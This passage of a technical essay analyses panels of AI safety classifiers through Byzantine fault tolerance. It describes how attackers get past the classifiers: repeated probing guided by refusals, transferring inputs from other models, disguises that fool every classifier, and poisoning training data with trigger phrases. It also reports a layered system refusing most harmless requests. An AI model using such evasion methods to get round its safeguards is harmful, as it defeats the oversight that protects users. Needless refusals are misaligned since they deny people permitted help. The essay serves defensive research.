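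Bad labels do not explain all shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.36 between probes on a set of simple factual statements with almost no labelling mistakes. The sentence-pair experiment also points to a shared bias. On the pairs that all nine judges got wrong, about half of their answers were "contradiction", although that was the correct answer for only 16.5% of all pairs. Safety classifiers could similarly all draw the line between harmless and harmful in a different place from where the operator would.

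Finally, some inputs are hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. When Knight and Leveson asked their students which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. The AI agents' failures also clustered, mostly in two of the fifteen conditions the program had to check.

Researchers disagree about how much of the correlation between models' errors is due to some inputs being harder than others, partly because they measure difficulty differently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured it by disagreement among human annotators, and attributed only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall to difficulty. But an input that people find easy may still be hard for language models. Yang instead measured an action's difficulty by how many of the other gates got it wrong, and attributed 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on the gates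 included and the definition of a miss. Yang concludes that the data can't establish difficulty's share, and that the remainder doesn't prove the judges have another flaw in common.

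## What changes when the input is written to pass every classifier?

In Castro and Liskov's model of Byzantine fault tolerance, the attacker can coordinate the faulty replicas and delay messages between the honest ones, but controls at most *f* replicas. A user who writes a harmful request controls none of the classifiers but writes the text they all read. The model sets no limit on how many honest classifiers that text can mislead.

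### The user as a faulty client

This user is what PBFT calls a faulty client. The protocol stays safe with any number of faulty clients, even if they collude with faulty replicas, but safety here means only that the honest replicas process clients' requests consistently. Castro and Liskov call this property "insufficient to guard against faulty clients", since a client can, for example, still write garbage into a shared file. Their remedy is access control, which includes revoking a client's permissions. An AI company can similarly suspend accounts, but it relies on the classifiers to recognize the harmful request first.

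Lamport and colleagues make a similar point about a faulty radar, which may supply meaningless values. A Byzantine protocol can only ensure that all processors use the same values. For important inputs, they recommend using several radars. A panel of classifiers can't add independent sources in this way, because the request comes only from the user. The model's answer offers some separate evidence, though the user influences that too.

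### What an attacker gains by choosing the input

The error rates in the earlier sections are averages over a set of inputs, but an attacker chooses which inputs to send. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) notes that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it. The seven classifiers in the earlier example each miss 41% of the hardest tenth of harmful inputs and 1% of the rest. More than two of them are wrong on 6% of harmful inputs overall. If an attacker sends only inputs from the hardest tenth, that figure rises to 60%.

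The attacker can often find those inputs by trial, because the system reveals its decision each time it answers or refuses. The panel's weaknesses stay the same until the panel changes. In the earlier common-cause example, an attacker who tries inputs at random gets past a 1-of-7 rule after about 50 attempts on average. If the errors were independent, it would take over a billion. An attacker who learns from refusals may need fewer attempts, but an operator can make each one harder by suspending accounts after a few refusals.

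Littlewood and Strigini describe the same contrast for servers. Using *N* servers multiplies an attacker's effort by *N* if the attacker has to guess a separate password for each, but adds almost nothing if one defect opens a back door in all of them.

The attacker may also be able to practice on other models. Research on transfer, including *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), has found that whether an input that fools one model also fools another depends strongly on how the two are related. Transfer is more common between models that share pretraining or an architecture.

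Tests on ordinary harmful inputs can overstate how much protection a panel of classifiers gives. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) selected harmful examples that five safety classifiers all flagged, then tested the classifiers on versions altered to get past them. On average across subject areas, WildGuard missed 20% of the altered versions, and the other four missed 65%, 68%, 78% and 93%.

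These rates add up to an average of 3.2 wrong verdicts per example. A Byzantine protocol with five members tolerates only one fault, and at least 56% of the examples must have produced two or more wrong verdicts. If *s* is that share, the average can be at most 5*s* + (1 − *s*), since each of these examples produced at most five wrong verdicts and each of the others at most one. However, this calculation groups failures by original example, and if each classifier faced its own altered version, a version that fooled one might not have fooled another. Kang and colleagues do not report how often all five failed together.

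Yang measured rules and language-model judges without an adaptive attacker, and expresses a joint miss rate as the number of independent layers that would produce it. If two judges each miss 10.5% and both miss 5.2%, they are worth ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. Pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. Yang also warns that even a value near 2 offers no assurance against an attack aimed at the inputs that both layers miss.

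### Three ways to measure shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied safeguards under attack directly. They used 100 harmful behaviors, meaning things a user might ask a model to do, and two older open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. Seven safeguards protected each model:

- a guard classifier with 8 billion parameters, which checks the request and the answer;
- two probes that read the protected model's activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer;
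- two filters that compute statistics of the request's text, one of how likely the text is and one of unusual tokens;
- an instruction that encourages the model to refuse;
- a component that runs the model on several altered copies of the request and follows the majority of the answers.

The first five safeguards can return a verdict, while the last two change what the model generates. Each attack took account of the safeguard it targeted and was run three times. An attack counted as successful if it got a harmful answer, so the success rates below also depend on whether the model itself refused.

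Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

1. Whether the same behaviors get past each safeguard when the attacker may write a different input for each.
2. Whether two safeguards fail on the same input. The formula for the joint miss rate of two classifiers needs this quantity.
3. What gets past the assembled system when the attacker targets it as a whole.

Suppose an attacker can use one text to get past safeguard A and another to get past safeguard B, and obtains the same instructions both times. The safeguards are then vulnerable on the same behavior, but if B catches the first text and A catches the second, neither text gets past both. A third text might get past both, and only an attack on the two safeguards together would reveal it.

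### Do the same behaviors get past different safeguards?

Alotaibi and Ahmed first ran an attack on Vicuna three times with no safeguard. The attack succeeded on about 74% of behaviors, and the average correlation of successes between pairs of runs was 0.62. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore appear to have a failure correlation of about 0.62.

No pair of real safeguards had a correlation measurably above the baseline of 0.62. Among the 15 pairs without the guard classifier, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five exceeded the baseline, but by at most 0.026, which kept them within the range of the three baseline estimates (0.56 to 0.66). The guard classifier's correlations with the others were close to zero, but it blocked almost everything, so there were few failures to compare.

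Much of the correlation arose because some behaviors were easier to elicit from the undefended model than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for this, the average correlation across the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Under a second method, which fits a difficulty for each behavior, difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation. This resembles Eckhardt and Lee's explanation for programs, except that much of the difficulty here depends on the model behind the safeguards.

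The experiment did not show that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond what repeated attacks on a bare model would produce. It also did not show that the safeguards are independent, because a correlation near 0.6 is far from zero. An attacker benefits from that correlation whatever its cause.

Llama-2 adds little evidence on this point. The attack succeeded on only about 15% of behaviors without safeguards, and the baseline estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. The first two runs alone would have given a baseline of 0.50 with no pair above it, which would have seemed to confirm the Vicuna result, but that agreement disappeared when the third run was included.

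The grading was also imperfect. One of the researchers checked 618 answers without seeing the automatic grades and labeled more of them harmful than the graders had. With these labels, the Vicuna baseline fell to 0.59, and still no pair scored above it.

### Do safeguards fail on the same input?

To measure the second quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final inputs from all the attacks on Vicuna and ran them through each safeguard and the undefended model. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any input, so both passed on the model's own answers. Each also had a correlation of 1 with the undefended model. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the undefended model in any such comparison, so that readers don't mistake this result for a shared blind spot.

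The guard classifier blocked 786 of the 800 inputs, the middle-layer probe 30 and the unusual-token filter 7. The other two safeguards that return verdicts blocked none, so a majority vote to block would have required the first three to agree, which could have happened on at most 7 inputs. Blocking an input when any one of the five flagged it would have stopped at least 786. The majority rule fails because most of the safeguards are ineffective against this attack, and a Byzantine protocol that correctly carried out the majority's verdict would fail for the same reason.

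The number of blocked inputs can also overstate how much a classifier protects a model. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 inputs, yet its failures had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model. Most of the inputs it blocked would not have produced a harmful answer.

Excluding the guard classifier, inputs prepared against one safeguard succeeded 72% of the time against that safeguard and 70% of the time against the others. These figures may overstate how well attacks transfer, because four of the seven safeguards had almost no effect on Vicuna and so gave an attacker little to overcome. Each attack was also run only once, so there is no estimate of how much the results would vary.

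### What gets past the assembled system?

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked combinations of safeguards directly. The table compares the results for Vicuna with two estimates from the separate tests. The first multiplies the attack success rates against each safeguard, as if the safeguards failed independently. The second counts the behaviors that got past every safeguard in the combination when each faced its own attack.

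| System | Rates multiplied | Behaviors past every member separately | Attack on the whole system | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard classifier | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Four different pairs | 48–55% | 59–67% | 66–76% | 65–73% |

Multiplying the six separate rates makes the system of six look four times as safe as it was, partly because each rate includes the model's own refusals, which are then counted six times.

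Counting shared behaviors gives a better estimate, but one that was still too low for the system of six and for all four pairs. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards. For the pairs, chance in the attacks may be a sufficient explanation. With no safeguard at all, two separate attacks would both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

of behaviors, although a single attack succeeds on 74%. The two text filters, which did almost nothing against this attack, show nearly the same gap, with an estimate of 65% and a measured rate of 72%. Requiring success in several separate runs thus makes a system look safer even if its parts have no effect.

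Layering can still help, since the system of six in the table let through fewer attacks than its best member. A second safeguard helps whenever it blocks something the first lets through, and correlation reduces this gain without removing it. However, none of the four pairs did better than its stronger member, and the difference between all seven safeguards and the guard classifier alone was too small to measure reliably. On Llama-2, the six safeguards without the guard classifier let through 6.3%, compared with 5.3% for their best member. All seven let through none of 300 attempts, compared with 1.3% for the guard classifier alone.

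The false alarm rate was high. Of 100 harmless requests, Vicuna alone refused 8 and the assembled system refused 83. At least one safeguard had led to a refusal on 60 of those 83 when tested separately, but no single safeguard had caused the model to refuse the other 23. On another set, designed to provoke needless refusals, the assembled system refused 398 of 400.

A panel of classifiers may not produce these extra refusals. In the assembled system, the refusal instruction and the altered copies changed what the model generated, which could produce refusals that neither caused alone. If all the classifiers judge the same unaltered request and a 1-of-*n* rule combines their verdicts, the panel blocks exactly those harmless requests that at least one member flags. An operator can then work out the panel's false alarms by recording every member's verdict on the same requests. These records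 don't predict how many attacks the panel will miss, because an attacker will write new inputs for the new panel.

### A different attack changes which safeguard is best

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the separate tests on Vicuna with a second kind of attack. This attack typically used 24 inputs per behavior instead of 720, so one would expect a lower success rate.

| Safeguard | Success of first attack | Success of second attack |
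|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal instruction | 75% | 7% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
| Unusual-token filter | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Altered copies | 65% | 19% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% |

The guard classifier was the only safeguard that the second attack got past more often than the first did. It cut the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but the second attack succeeded against it 19% of the time, almost as often as against the undefended model. The smaller number of attempts cannot explain this increase. The refusal instruction did nothing against the first attack but was the most effective safeguard against the second. An operator who had tested only the first attack would probably have kept the guard classifier and dropped the instruction.

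The main finding about pairs held up better. Under the second attack, the baseline correlation was 0.30, and only one of the 15 pairs without the guard classifier exceeded it, by 0.03. But two attacks on two small models from 2023 cannot show how a modern panel would perform against other attacks.

Ordinary test data can be an even poorer guide than a single attack. On Vicuna, the middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the inputs prepared against it in the first attack.

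Attacks that raise a classifier's miss rate are a problem for any rule that weights votes by measured accuracy, such as Chair and Varshney's. If an operator assumed the guard classifier's miss rate was 3% and an attacker raised it to 19%, the aggregator would treat each of the classifier's "allow" votes as about six times stronger evidence of harmlessness than it was.

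## How can the number of wrong votes be limited?

A Byzantine protocol assumes that at most *f* classifiers will be wrong, so an operator needs a separate reason to believe this. Several designs each limit the wrong votes from a particular cause. Running different software on separately managed machines limits how many classifiers one intruder or bug can reach, and splitting the training data limits how many votes a poisoned example can change. Neither method limits how many classifiers a cleverly worded request can mislead.

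### Different software on every machine

Castro and Liskov's original PBFT library required every replica to run the same code, so a single bug could make all of them fail on the same request. *BASE* (Castro, Rodrigues and Liskov, 2003) removed this restriction. It defines a common specification for the service and puts a small wrapper around each existing program to make its behavior match the specification. For example, file servers may label files differently, and the wrapper replaces these labels with shared ones. Another piece of code converts each program's stored data into a common format, so that the other replicas can repair a damaged one.

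Using existing software avoids much of the cost of N-version programming, because competing vendors already maintain several file systems and databases. Castro and colleagues ran a file service on four replicas, each with a different operating system: Linux, Solaris, OpenBSD or FreeBSD. Their test workload took 1,662 seconds on this service, compared with 1,599 on an unreplicated OpenBSD server and 338 on an unreplicated Linux server. The Linux server was much faster partly because it confirmed changes before they were safely on disk.

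BASE also restarts each replica from a clean state at regular intervals, even if nothing seems wrong. The requirement that fewer than one-third of the replicas be faulty then applies to each short window instead of the system's whole lifetime. In one test with identical replicas, the window was about six minutes.

An operator can apply both ideas to the machines that run its classifiers, in addition to using separate administrators as Castro and Liskov recommended. Restarting a classifier from a verified copy removes any changes an intruder has made to it, but the restarted classifier has the same weights and therefore the same blind spots. Castro and colleagues measured speed and the amount of new code, but did not test whether the four operating systems fail independently. Their method works best when a specification determines the right answer, as it does for reading a file but rarely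 does for judging whether a request is harmful.

### What blockchains learned from shared faults

Honest parties can also disagree because they run different software. In March 2013 a Bitcoin miner produced a block with more transaction inputs than any earlier one. Computers running the new version 0.8 of the software accepted it, but some running older versions rejected it. Andresen (2013), in *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem*, traced the rejections to a setting that limited how many locks the older versions' database could hold at once. This block needed more locks than the setting allowed, so the setting had unintentionally become a rule about which blocks were valid. Version 0.8 used a different database without that limit.

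The chain split in two. About 60% of the computing power was on the 0.8 side, so the older chain was unlikely to overtake it. Two mining pools then went back to version 0.7, which cost them significant money but moved the majority to the older chain and ended the split. In the meantime, someone had spent the same money twice to see whether it was possible.

No miner had attacked the network, so honest miners had the majority of the computing power throughout. The network still split because they were unknowingly applying different rules. Using one version everywhere would not have ruled out the problem either. Andresen points out that two copies of version 0.7.2 could have disagreed, because the number of locks a block needed depended on how each computer had arranged its data on disk.

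Classifiers may also have accidental limits of this kind. If three of four classifiers read only the first part of a long document, all three can vote to allow a harmful passage near the end, even if the models are very different.

Ethereum, another blockchain, gives its participants a financial reason to avoid shared faults. Its validators deposit money and lose part of it if they break certain rules, for example by backing two conflicting blocks. They lose more if many others break the rules at about the same time. According to eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide to Ethereum, the extra penalty depends on all the validators punished in the 18 days before and the 18 days after. If these validators have a combined balance of *S*, all validators together have *T*, and the validator in question has *B*, the penalty is

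min(*B*, 3*SB*/*T*),

which the software rounds down to a whole number of ether, eth2book adds. For a validator with 32 ether, it is zero if the punished validators hold 1% of the total, 9 ether if they hold 10%, and all 32 if they hold a third. One-third is also the share of faulty participants at which Byzantine agreement is no longer guaranteed.

The reasoning, according to *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, is that a large operator can divide its money among many accounts, but its mistakes will tend to appear in all of them at once. A draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal would apply the same principle to validators that merely go offline together, for instance because they share a cloud provider or run the same program. Péter Szilágyi, an Ethereum developer quoted by Unchained, called software diversity "exceedingly important" because of these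 penalties.

An operator could put a similar clause in its contracts with classifier vendors and charge a vendor more for a miss that other vendors' classifiers share. GenLayer's penalties do the opposite and punish validators for dissenting. A classifier's miss is harder to establish than an Ethereum violation, because signed messages can prove that a validator backed conflicting blocks, but nobody knows that a classifier missed a harmful request until someone labels it. Penalties also encourage diversity without guaranteeing any particular *f*.

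### Disjoint training data

An attacker who cannot break into a classifier may still be able to poison its training data, for example by adding examples that teach it to allow any request containing a certain phrase. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit how many votes such an attack can change:

1. A hash function assigns each training example to one of *k* groups. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding an example does not move any other.
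2. The operator trains one classifier on each group, with a procedure that always produces the same classifier from the same data.
3. The *k* classifiers vote on each input, and the label with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one example changes only one group, and therefore at most one vote. Altering an example can change two votes, because the altered version may belong to a different group. Levine and Feizi count an alteration as one removal and one addition.

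Suppose nine classifiers trained this way vote on a request, seven to block and two to allow. Each vote the attacker flips takes one from "block" and gives one to "allow", so the lead of five shrinks by two. After two flips the vote is five to four, and after three it is four to five. The decision is therefore certain to stay the same if the attacker adds or removes up to two examples, or alters one. In general, if the winner has *v*₁ votes and the runner-up *v*₂, the winner still leads after *m* changes as long as

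*v*₁ − *m* > *v*₂ + *m*,

which means that *m* must be less than (*v*₁ − *v*₂)/2. If ties go to the winner, *m* can also equal this number.

This is called a certificate, and the operator can compute one for every input from the votes alone. It also holds if the poisoned examples are already in the data. If there are at most two, training without them would have led to the same decision. However, the certificate concerns only whether the decision would change, not whether it is right. If the seven votes had been to allow a harmful request, the same certificate would have applied to that wrong decision.

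To withstand a larger attack, the operator needs more groups, which leaves less data for each classifier. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for two image tasks. The last column gives the number of additions or removals for which at least half of the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

| Task | Groups | One classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
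|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Classifiers can learn digits from a few dozen examples, but on the photographs, splitting the data further made them so weak that the vote tolerated fewer changes. Safety classifiers would probably have the same problem with rare attacks. If the training data contains 40 examples of an attack and the operator divides the data into 50 groups, about 45% of the classifiers will be trained without any examples of it.

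Later work suggests that this drawback is hard to avoid. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most data-efficient method can learn a task from *n* clean examples, the number of poisoned examples that any defense can tolerate in a training set of *N* is at most proportional to *N*/*n*. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible result. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends Deep Partition Aggregation by using each small part of the data to train more than one classifier. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that these defenses also cover backdoors, such as a secret phrase, as long as the phrase has no effect on a classifier trained on clean data.

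Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They divided 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing a software tool into 500 groups and trained a copy of a small language model on each group. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the copies together choose a different valid tool call. Together, the copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. Running all 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one copy, though running them in parallel on enough processors could remove the delay.

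Voting also helped in a test where the certificate gave no guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned a tenth of another dataset, which they divided into only 20 groups, so practically every group must have contained poisoned examples. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 49% of the time against a single model trained on all the data and 6% of the time against the vote.

All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model. If someone had poisoned its pretraining data, the poison could have affected every vote, even with the later training data divided. The certificate therefore covers only the examples that the operator divided. Levine and Feizi made a similar restriction explicit in a variant of their method. All classifiers in this variant learn from the same unlabeled images, but each sees only its own group's labels. On the photographs, 1,000 such classifiers together reached 89% accuracy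 and tolerated 392 changed labels. This certificate covers only changes to the labels, so the shared images must be trustworthy.

Companies usually build safety classifiers on large pretrained models, so they are in the same position as Ghitu and Wicker. A certificate covering all the training data would require classifiers that share no pretraining data either, which would make each one far weaker. Disjoint data also doesn't make errors independent, because an attack missing from the whole dataset is missing from every group.

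### Consensus sampling

An operator might also suspect one of the models that write the answers. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method for combining several such models into one that is nearly as safe as the safest of them. The method is meant for harm that a classifier might be unable to detect, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. It compares how likely each model was to produce an answer, so it combines the models that generate answers rather than the verdicts of classifiers.

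The operator has *k* models, assumes that at least *s* of them are safe without knowing which, and sets a maximum number of rounds *R*. Each round works as follows:

1. Choose one of the models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Compute the probability with which each of the *k* models would have written exactly this answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these values divided by the average of all *k*.

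If no answer passes in *R* rounds, the system abstains. Suppose there are three models and *s* is two. If their probabilities for an answer are 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, the system accepts it with probability 0.085/0.09, or 94%. If one model gives an answer a probability of 0.6 and the other two each give it 0.001, the system accepts it only 0.5% of the time.

The guarantee follows from a short calculation. The chance that an answer comes up in a given round is the average of all *k* probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the *s* lowest. That can't be more than the average for any particular set of *s* models, including the safest ones. Adding up all unsafe answers and all rounds gives

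risk of the system ≤ *R* × average risk of the safest *s* models.

If the two safest models each give an unsafe answer one time in a million and *R* is 10, the system gives one at most one time in 100,000, whatever the third model does. This bound holds for any set of answers, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

Abstention makes this guarantee possible, and how often the system abstains depends on how similar the safe models are. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lower of the two probabilities they assign. If the overlap is 0.2 for the two safe models in the example, the system abstains with probability at most 0.9^*R* for *R* rounds. This limit is 35% for 10 rounds. Bringing it below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the bound on the risk more than fourfold. Kalai and colleagues warn that for long texts the overlap can be so small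 that the system would almost always abstain. The bound on the risk does not require most of the models to be safe. But if *s* is half of *k* or less, the other models can force the system to abstain every time by assigning zero probability to every answer the safe models might write.

Kalai and colleagues ran a sanity check with 30 image prompts, in which one of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would have returned such an image a third of the time, while consensus sampling never did. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. The case was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely.

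The guarantee is only relative to the safest *s* models. If every model gives an unsafe answer to some prompt half of the time, the bound for two rounds is 100%, so it offers no protection. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *s* models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models.

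Consensus sampling adds little when applied to verdicts. A classifier that always returns the same verdict on an input gives that verdict a probability of 1 and the other 0. The average of the *s* lowest probabilities for a verdict is then above zero only if more than *k* − *s* classifiers return it. If *f* = *k* − *s* is the number of classifiers the operator doesn't trust, the verdict needs at least *f* + 1 matching votes, the same number PBFT's client requires. In the earlier example of four classifiers, one of them a traitor, two votes to block and two to allow would make the two verdicts equally likely to pass.

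### A variant that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful, and proposes a variant that always answers. If all *R* rounds fail, the variant takes the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance, up to *s* of them. It scores each answer by adding up the *k* − *s* highest probabilities the models gave that answer, then returns the one with the largest total.

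If *Z* is the chance that a single round of the original method accepts an answer, the risk of the variant is at most

*R* × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − *Z*)^*R* × (risk of the fallback).

The paper argues that the second term becomes negligible as *R* grows. But (1 − *Z*)^*R* is also the probability that the original method abstains, and in the paper's own tests that was far from negligible. The tests simulated groups of safe and unsafe models, based on the output probabilities of three real ones. These are the average results:

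| Situation | Method | Answer from a safe model | No answer | Answer from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Original | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe minority | Variant | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Unsafe models collude | Original | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Unsafe models collude | Variant | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The paper measures safety by the share of answers that come from safe models and concludes that the variant is much safer. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that the variant also returned answers from unsafe models about twice as often. The variant is more useful than the original because it always answers, but when an answer might help someone build a weapon, returning none is better than returning one from an unsafe model.

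### Measuring the panel in advance

An operator can also test a panel on labeled inputs before relying on it. Chen uses the co-failure rate to calculate the most that a panel could gain over its best member. Since a vote's accuracy cannot exceed one minus the co-failure rate *β*, the gain over a best member with accuracy *A* is at most

(1 − *β*) − *A*.

On Chen's mathematics benchmark, the best of the 67 models solved 83.6% of the problems. The observed co-failure rate of 5.2% would allow a gain of up to 11.2 percentage points. The true rate may be as low as 3.0%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, so a cautious upper limit on the gain is 97.0% − 83.6% = 13.4 points. If even that gain would not justify the cost of running a panel, the operator can drop the idea without building one.

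Even when the possible gain is large, a panel may achieve little of it. Chen tested four programs that tried to choose the best of 15 models for each question, and none achieved more than 9% of the possible gain.

To test a Byzantine limit, the operator should count the harmful inputs on which more than *f* classifiers are wrong. Even if a test finds none, the true rate may be above zero. The operator needs about 3,000 labeled harmful inputs with no such failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, and about three million to be equally confident that it is below one in a million.

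Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They give two models pairs of claims in which exactly one claim is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If both models accept both claims in a pair, they have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on how often the two models accept the same false claim.

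In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of these 10, both also accept the true claim and so contradict themselves. The method therefore certifies a shared error rate of at least 6%, while the real rate is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim and so does not contradict itself. If both reject it, their answers look just like two correct ones.

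How much the method detects depends on the models. With written answers, it certified 71% to 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, partly because the models tended to say "yes" to everything. After a correction for this tendency, it certified 30% to 78%. If developers train models to answer such pairs consistently, the bound can fall to nearly zero even if the models share just as many errors. Gorbett and colleagues proved that unlabeled answers cannot support a higher lower bound without further assumptions.

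An operator could query each classifier twice about a request, once on whether it is harmful and once on whether it is harmless. A classifier that outputs "yes" both times is unreliable on that request, but the contradiction doesn't show whether its usual verdict would be correct, a miss or a false alarm.

Neither measurement covers inputs that an attacker chooses afterwards. Chen's confidence interval applies to future inputs only if they resemble the test inputs, for example because both are random samples of the same traffic. An attacker who finds one disguise that fools the whole panel can use it in every request, and the co-failure rate on those requests will be 100% regardless of the test result. Gorbett and colleagues' method gives only a lower bound on errors among the pairs it was given, so it can't show that errors are rare even on those pairs.

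### Review when the classifiers disagree

If a panel's members disagree, the operator can pass the request to a human reviewer instead of relying on the vote, or abstain by having a less capable model answer it. Human review can combine the low miss rate of a 1-of-*n* rule with few false alarms, because the reviewer can allow harmless requests that only one classifier flagged.

The main drawback is the time reviewers need. In the earlier example, five independent classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests and flag 2% of harmless ones, and one request in a thousand is harmful. Per million requests, the classifiers disagree on about 410 harmful ones and 96,000 harmless ones. It is better to block a request if four or five classifiers flag it, allow it if none or one does, and send the rest to a reviewer. The reviewers then receive about 80 harmful requests and 3,800 harmless ones, and on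 average fewer than one harmful request gets through without review. Users whose requests are reviewed still have to wait, which may be acceptable when an AI agent is about to delete a database but not in most chatbot conversations.

These figures assume that the classifiers err independently. In the earlier common-cause example, a disguise on 2% of harmful requests fools all seven classifiers. They all vote to allow these requests, so the panel would not abstain on any of them and no reviewer would see them. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often disagreement between two models reveals an error. The second model disagreed on an average of only 39% or 43% of the false claims that the more accurate model accepted, depending on the type of probe.

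Reviewers could also check some of the cases on which the classifiers agree. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two models had both accepted and trained a detector to rank them by how likely they were to be false. On simple factual statements, reviewers who checked the top tenth of the list would find 78% of the shared errors. But the detector needed labeled examples of shared errors, and on new kinds of data its chance of ranking a shared error above a true claim fell from 82% to between 64% and 66%, averaged over the datasets. Guessing would give 50%.

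Checking requests at random requires no detector but finds very little. If one request in a thousand is harmful and 2% of those have a disguise that fools all seven classifiers, 20 harmful requests in a million get through. Reviewers would have to read about 50,000 requests to find one.
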